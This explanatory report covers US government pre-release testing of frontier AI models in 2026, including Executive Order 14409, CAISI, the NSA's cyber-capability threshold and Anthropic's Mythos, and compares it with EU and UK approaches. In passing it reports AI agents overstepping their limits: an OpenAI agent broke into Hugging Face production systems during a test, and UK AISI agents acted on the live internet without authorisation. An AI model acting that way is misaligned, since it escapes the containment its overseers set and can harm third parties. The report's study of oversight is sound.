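# US government testing of frontier AI models before release, compared with European approaches

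## What is pre-release testing, and which bodies do it?

Pre-release testing means having someone other than the developer examine an AI model before outside users receive it. In the United States, developers take part by agreement. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to design a further voluntary scheme. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on the makers of the most capable models. In Britain, a government institute tests models with the developers' consent.

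Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, uses a similar definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It notes that the benchmark moves, so a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other developers. The legal categories are different. In the American order, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no public definition exists. The AI Act uses its own category, the "model with systemic risk".

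Governments want early access to models mainly because some capabilities help both attackers and defenders, so whoever has the model first gains time. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, but gave a small group of companies access. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, those companies reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and they could start repairs before the flaws became public. Officials who first learn of such a model on launch day don't get that time to prepare. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* likewise says officials want to understand the security implications before a model reaches the market.

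Another motive is that governments want to use these models themselves. "We want access to all the models," the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) said in August, as reported in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or using it to look for weaknesses in classified networks. None of these is a test of the model, so a report that an agency "has access" does not show whether the agency is testing it.

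### What counts as release

A frontier model seldom goes from the laboratory to the public in one step. The usual stages, some of which a developer may skip or merge, are these:

1. Internal use. The developer's staff test the model and put it to work, for instance on the company's own code.
2. A small group of partners. Anthropic's Mythos began this way, with a few companies that run critical infrastructure.
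3. Paid access. Business customers or subscribers reach the model over the internet, sometimes after vetting. It stays on servers that the developer controls.
4. General availability. Anyone who signs up can use the model, and the developer can still change it or switch it off.
5. Published weights. The developer posts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their leading models closed and stop short of this stage.

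"Before release" can mean before the start of any stage after the first. The American order uses the start of stage two. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a covered model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations chosen to receive it early. The public launch may come weeks later. OpenAI, for example, opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group on 26 June 2026 and to the public in July. A test that ended on 1 July would have finished before the public launch but after outsiders had begun using the models.

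A European case is harder to classify. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 around September 2026. At that point, Anthropic had released the model only to a limited number of organisations, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA got access before the general public but three months after the first outside users (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026), so under the definition above, it tested the model after release.

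Harm can also occur at stage one, before a model has customers. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. A government test in the last month before launch cannot prevent accidents earlier in development, and testing itself carries some risk.

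Timing matters most at stage five, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. After publication, however, a government can run its own tests without anyone's permission. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies have been doing this with Chinese models on secure infrastructure.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a program and write working code to exploit it. A safeguard test measures how well the developer's protections stop users from misusing those capabilities. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding separate filters (classifiers) that screen its inputs and outputs. UK AISI has separate lines of research on how much AI can assist cyberattacks and how well current safeguards prevent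 misuse.

If a tester asks a model with its safeguards on for an exploit and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's capability, because the model may or may not have been able to write the exploit. A developer that reports only scores with the safeguards on can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way around them.

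A chemistry benchmark from October 2026 tested both capability and safeguards. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, developed it with the US Commerce Department's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale put 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses to roughly 30 frontier models. On capability, the models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. On safeguards, the models answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use, which Scale's research lead called the most surprising finding. Capability and safeguards can change independently, since a developer can quickly tighten a filter without changing what the model knows about chemistry.

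Neither test covers what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. The unauthorised actions in the British runs are an example of this behaviour, which UK AISI studies in its work on alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (whether people can oversee them if they do not).

### How much the tester can see

What a test can establish depends on how much access to the model the developer gives testers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the range of access.

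In "black-box" testing, the tester sends prompts to the model and reads its answers. This catches many problems, but no sample of prompts covers everything a user might type, and the results depend heavily on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's abilities.

A developer can also supply a version with reduced safeguards, either a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse or the normal model with its filters off. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, because the tester sees only outputs. It matters a lot for capability tests, because refusals no longer hide what the model can do. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers "frequently" give US government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards.

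With deeper, "grey-box" access, testers may see the probabilities behind each word of output, or train the model further on data they choose, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. "White-box" access also lets them see all of the model's internal workings and alter them. People often call this having the weights, but the weights need not leave the developer's servers, because testers can work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. Developers have reason to be cautious, since a tester with this much access could reconstruct parts of a valuable model, and criminals could use a leaked record of successful attacks. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal protections can probably contain these risks. They would match access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a large increase in capability.

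Some reviewers get only documents, which can cover the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. Their usefulness varies widely. Full transcripts let an outsider check whether a low score reflects a real limit or a poor test. The least useful is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Documents are most useful alongside access to the model, because on their own they leave the reviewer dependent on the developer's honesty and skill.

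Short testing periods limit what evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. This minimum is about as long as the 30-day maximum in the American order.

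### Testing, licensing and disclosure

Testing produces knowledge about a model, but by itself it leaves the developer free to release the model whatever the result. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission to release a model. A licensing authority would normally want tests, but its power comes from being able to refuse permission. A disclosure duty requires the developer to give information to a regulator or the public, and it can apply even to a company that never gives outsiders access to its model and never waits for approval.

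Much of the later argument depends on which of these a government is actually doing. The American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has nonetheless created a licensing system, and cites OpenAI's statement that it began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the government's request. On paper, OpenAI agreed to a request, but the order's wording does not settle whether the company could safely have refused, which depends on power and incentives.

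European law imposes disclosure duties and lets the regulator order a model off the market. That power is severe, but the regulator has to find a fault before using it, whereas a licensing system would require the developer to wait for approval before release.

### The bodies

Five public bodies come up often in this field, and only one can legally compel a developer to make a model available for examination.

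The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI, and adds that the office has too few staff for the job.

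ENISA advises on and supports cybersecurity across the EU. The Commission has confirmed that the agency received Mythos 5 to evaluate its cyber capabilities, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). ENISA negotiated access with Anthropic, so its testing depends on the company's agreement, even though the EU's AI Office has powers of compulsion.

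The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after launch. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has no regulatory powers and relies on developers' cooperation. techUK (2024), a British trade association, explained that the institute's evaluations serve as warnings of potential harm and do not certify a system as safe.

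The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the nearest American counterpart. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but most of the documents and arguments about it use the older name. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center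 for AI safety* (2026).

The NSA is the Defense Department agency responsible for intercepting communications and conducting cyber operations. Under the June 2026 order, its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as covered frontier models. The agency needs a developer's agreement to receive an unreleased model, but not to designate one as covered. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). It is unclear how the agency would assess a model that its developer had not shared. Once the model is on sale, the NSA could presumably test it as any other customer can.

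## How did the United States come to test models before release?

The US government began testing unreleased models under President Biden, through agreements with two developers, alongside a reporting requirement. President Trump abolished the requirement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but testing continued. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed enough of Trump's officials that they began expanding the testing.

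### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, which is close to what Anthropic announced about two and a half years later. A model that met the definition was still covered if its developer added safeguards.

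Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to share the results of any red-team tests they had done on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves.

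The Commerce Department could decide which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing it will use. But the amount of computing is only a loose guide to what a model can do. The June 2026 order instead uses a classified threshold for cyber capability.

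Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He therefore didn't need Congress to pass a new law, but the next president could also end the duty without Congress.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis", with no deadline tied to a launch. Officials received the companies' own results, and the section gave them no power to delay or block a model. Accounts of the order sometimes overstate these requirements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, for instance, describes the order as telling companies to run safety tests and share the results before release.

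### Testing by agreement

Government testing developed separately. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and on 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the developers. NIST described the agreements as the first of their kind between the US government and industry.

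Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duty. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told agencies to remove obstacles to AI development. The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, because they were agreements with the companies and could outlast the order.

But the new administration mostly criticized AI safety. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", his term for people who stoked fear to get regulation that suited them.

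In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that censorship and regulation had for too long been justified as national security. The tasks he gave CAISI still had much in common with the institute's earlier work. It would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to check adversaries' models for hidden backdoors and to resist foreign regulation he considered needlessly burdensome to American companies.

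The White House published its AI Action Plan a month later. The law firm McDermott describes it in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) as a strategy for faster innovation, more infrastructure and international leadership, with the stated goal of cutting "red tape and onerous regulation". But the plan also asked CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to assess foreign models for vulnerabilities and malicious behaviour. The administration was therefore committed, on paper, to testing frontier models well before Mythos. CAISI also continued this work, publishing an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

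### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free usage.

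An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to crash the machine or take it over. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

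The researchers searched for previously unknown flaws by putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and giving the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit if it found one. It found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that led to this discovery cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

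Several details help explain why this changed minds in Washington, where warnings about AI had recently met with scorn. Attackers would no longer need much skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Repairs were slow, and more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed when Carlini and colleagues published their results. The model's abilities came from general progress in coding and reasoning, not from training specific to these tasks, so other developers could expect to match them soon. OpenAI did so within weeks with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

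Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as happened with earlier automated testing tools. But they think attackers could have the advantage at first, when early access would help defenders most.

### Washington's response

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Friday that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

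For a while, some officials were trying to bring Mythos into government while others were removing Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting the label in court. Anthropic had insisted on ruling out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance rather than let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Even so, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

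Vance changed his tone as well. In a call that April with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, he warned that models like Mythos could lead to attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not handle. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) traces much of what followed to that call. Officials then asked Anthropic not to go ahead with its plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. The White House was therefore already influencing who could use a frontier model, though it had published no rules for doing so.

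Others in the administration thought this was an overreaction. Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in late March but still advised the president, said on his podcast that he saw no existential threat as long as people used the new tools to strengthen their defences. Those who wanted action also disagreed among themselves. Bessent believed that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to officials cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

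### The agreements of 5 May 2026

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on AI oversight that might include a formal review of new models. Officials had already described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). The next day CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release and do related research. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

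The main change was that the new agreements support testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick's 2025 list had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. The agreements also let evaluators from across government take part, and NIST says they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

Platformer wrote that the result looked a lot like Biden's system. In both, companies showed the government what their new models could do. But Biden had required companies to report their own results, whereas CAISI examined the models itself and needed the companies' consent. Officials could therefore learn more under the new arrangement, but companies could leave it more easily.

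CAISI was unsettled at the time. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days (Axios). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the conservative Daily Signal, that the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its webpage by 20 May.

### The draft order

While CAISI was signing agreements, officials were arguing over how far the executive order should go. On 6 May Hassett compared the coming process to the Food and Drug Administration's, under which a drug needs approval before anyone can sell it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that opposes heavy government intervention, replied that adopting this approach would upend the president's own pro-growth policy. The Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make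 testing of advanced models mandatory.

The draft officials settled on was much milder than the FDA comparison suggested. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a leaked copy in full. Most of it concerned the government's own defences. Agencies would secure their networks, hire more cybersecurity staff and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

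Section 3 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. A clause that survives in the signed order ruled out any mandatory licensing scheme. The draft did not specify what should happen if the government found a model dangerous, a gap that Mitchell's sources had pointed out before the planned signing.

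CAISI already had agreements with the main developers, but a former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that agencies now felt ready to examine models on their own. In earlier tests, the official said, companies had done "a lot of hand holding" and had largely explained what they expected a model to do (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*).

### The cancelled signing

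The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China, that he did not want to get in the way of that, and that the order "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

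Most accounts hold Sacks responsible for the cancellation. He told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation", and said only "doomers" wanted the order. Inside the White House, people at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff supported the objectors (Semafor). Politico offered another possible reason, that several top chief executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies.

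These accounts come mainly from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, so it is hard to say how much each call mattered. The AI industry was not united against the government. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Musk's xAI had agreed to pre-release testing only 16 days earlier. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, conclude that the opponents objected less to coercion than to the government having "any settled role at all". That fits Sacks's reported argument quite well, but it is more of a guess for Musk and Zuckerberg, because reports of their calls give few details of what they said.

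There were also practical objections. Ninety days is a long time in this industry, and a developer that took part would launch later than a rival that didn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein said it was unclear whether CAISI had the resources to review every model that might be submitted in a 90-day window, and cited Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models within three months. An industry source asked Axios whether a company that had shared a model with Washington could still give it to allied governments for their own safety tests during those 90 days. The same source questioned why the Treasury, which has little expertise in software security, should lead the work on vulnerabilities. The Treasury's role most likely reflects Bessent's influence.

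### Was the draft mandatory?

Testing would have been voluntary under the draft Trump rejected, according to the leaked text. The section on frontier models includes the word "voluntary", developers "would be able to" provide access, and nothing in the draft penalises those who decline. CyberScoop's sources and Axios also described the testing as voluntary on the day of the cancellation. Some reports, however, say that the draft would have made testing compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, for example, describes a mandatory 90-day review that became a voluntary 30-day one.

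The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft. Mitchell reported on 20 May that officials had previously considered a draft that required early government access to new models, and that some had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. By then, her sources said, the draft provided only for voluntary vetting. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have been mandatory. The evidence for that earlier draft comes from anonymous accounts, and neither report says how long its review would have lasted. It is well established that testing was already voluntary in the draft Trump declined to sign, so Sacks and the chief executives cannot have made it voluntary with their calls that week.

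### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found it nearly identical to the May draft, except that it shortened early access from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) identified one other notable change. The agencies designing the framework would now consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, whereas the draft had named only the director.

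It isn't clear who chose 30 days. Some companies had asked for 14, so the figure looks like a compromise, though Fortune (2026) reports that others in the industry had expected a longer review. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, called the cut a minor win for the technology industry. In his view, Sacks won the delay but failed in his larger aim, since Trump still signed practically the same document.

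Cooksey is right about the wording, but the shorter window could matter more in practice than he allows. If developers released six covered models every three months and gave the government the full 90 days with each, testers would be examining about six at any time. With 30 days, they would be examining about two, but would have only a third as long for each.

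## What does the 2026 executive order ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409 formally places no duties on developers. It directed federal agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers, both within 60 days of 2 June 2026. The order is public, but the framework contains the working rules, and the administration has refused to release it, even after a lawsuit.

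### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3 of the order gives the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These departments must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST.

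These departments have to "develop and maintain" a classified process for benchmarking models, which means scoring them on a set of tasks to compare them. The process measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the departments use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Because they have to maintain the process, they can presumably move the threshold later. If they never do, every new frontier model will probably exceed it before long.

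The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and other defence officials. Read strictly, the Federal Register text has the director determine only where the threshold lies, but the Federation of American Scientists interprets it as also letting the director decide which models meet that threshold. NIST helps to design the scheme, but the director doesn't have to consult it, so its testing centre, CAISI, has no guaranteed say in which models meet the threshold.

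Under the order, agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models". This suggests that developers could run the test themselves, but the order doesn't promise that. A developer that has not seen the threshold has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

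### What developers may do

Under the framework, developers "would be able to" do three things:

1. Ask the government to determine whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early.

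The order sets no penalty for a developer that does none of what it asks, and it cites no statute that could authorize one. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without such a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It states only the purpose of early access, which is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 gives some idea of who might benefit. It requires Homeland Security to help small hospitals, banks and utilities get tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

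The clause that rules out mandatory licensing only prevents officials from reading section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models without relying on section 3. Section 5 also contains a clause, common in executive orders, that denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. A developer therefore could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for longer than 30 days.

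The White House has denied that any of this is oversight. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by Daily, Halse and colleagues, quotes a social media post in which the White House said that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### When the 30 days run

The window ends when the model is due to go to "other trusted partners", though many reports say it ends at public release. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a window of up to 30 days before models' "public release". Just Security noted the mistake in early coverage, and a law-firm note on Mondaq follows the order's wording.

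OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went to a small group on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, shows how much the difference can matter. A full window would have run from 27 May to 26 June if counted back from the first release, or from 9 June to 9 July if counted back from the public launch. In the second case, outsiders would have been using the model for the last 13 days of the window. Neither window existed in practice because the agencies had not finished the framework, and the first window would have opened six days before Trump signed the order.

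Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before its partners received it would still satisfy the wording. The order doesn't specify whether the period starts when the developer asks about coverage, when the NSA answers or when testers can use the model. It also doesn't specify what happens if the developer changes the model during it, or whether the government must give up its access at the end.

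The order sets no date for the public launch. Just Security points out that a developer and the government could keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. This seems unlikely to become normal because most developers need paying customers, but the order would not prevent it.

The order does not call the government's access "exclusive", and it does not specify whether a developer may let an allied government test the model during the same month. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that is suing for the framework, misreads the order on this point when it describes the access as "exclusive" in its *Complaint* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved in mid-October.

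### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Early access helps defenders little unless someone fixes the flaws that the models find. Section 2 of the order therefore keeps the May draft's Treasury-led clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join. The clearinghouse has to coordinate scans and fixes, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which are most urgent.

The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it had already begun receiving reports. It did not disclose the participants or their terms. According to Protect Democracy, the information-sharing depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such data. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and a senior official admitted that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

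### What the text leaves out

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the definition even if it could help somebody make a biological weapon or tended to escape human control. These other dangers don't trigger anything in the order, though CAISI can examine some of them under its own agreements.

The order's threshold determines which models are covered, but the order doesn't define when a covered model is too dangerous to release. Strictly speaking, a developer therefore can't fail the testing. If testers found something alarming on day 20, they could tell the developer and ask it to wait, but the order doesn't specify whether they should, what they could ask for, or what would happen if the developer refused.

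In practice, officials had begun asking for limits on releases within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, said that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". According to the paper, even the administration did not seem to know what precautions would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

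The order also provides no appeal against a designation. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot take the matter to another official under the order, and has no right to see the reasons. It can leave the scheme, but leaving does not undo the designation.

### The August framework

The framework could have filled many of these gaps, but a White House official would not describe its contents. The official said on 3 August that the agencies had completed it by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results.

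The next day, White House staff went through the document with the industry. Forlini's sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, and Mitchell of the Daily Signal also lists Google. More than a dozen firms attended, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 高 also reports that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together, with no single official in charge.

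Some attendees told Mitchell that they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because the framework would change as the technology did. Forlini's sources described the document as a current draft, although the White House had called it complete.

Officials clarified that open-weight models, those with published weights, were exempt for now but might be covered later. The order itself does not contain this exemption. It is odd from a security point of view, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but it matters less while the leading American developers keep their weights private.

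The order doesn't require the administration to publish the framework, and the administration has been vague about why it won't. It declined to comment when Axios revealed the plan in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The official who spoke on 3 August said that some things may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still evolving.

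### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, to request the framework from four agencies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's complete text, the names of participants, the terms for taking part and the legal authority. It does not cover the classified benchmark or threshold.

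The National Cyber Director's office replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration that Protect Democracy filed in court. The group sued on 1 September. It argued that the usual delays would make the records worthless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may involve decisions under rules that outsiders can't check.

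The government's first response ran to 132 pages, nearly all of it blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, could learn little from it except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. In a report filed jointly with the government on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record.

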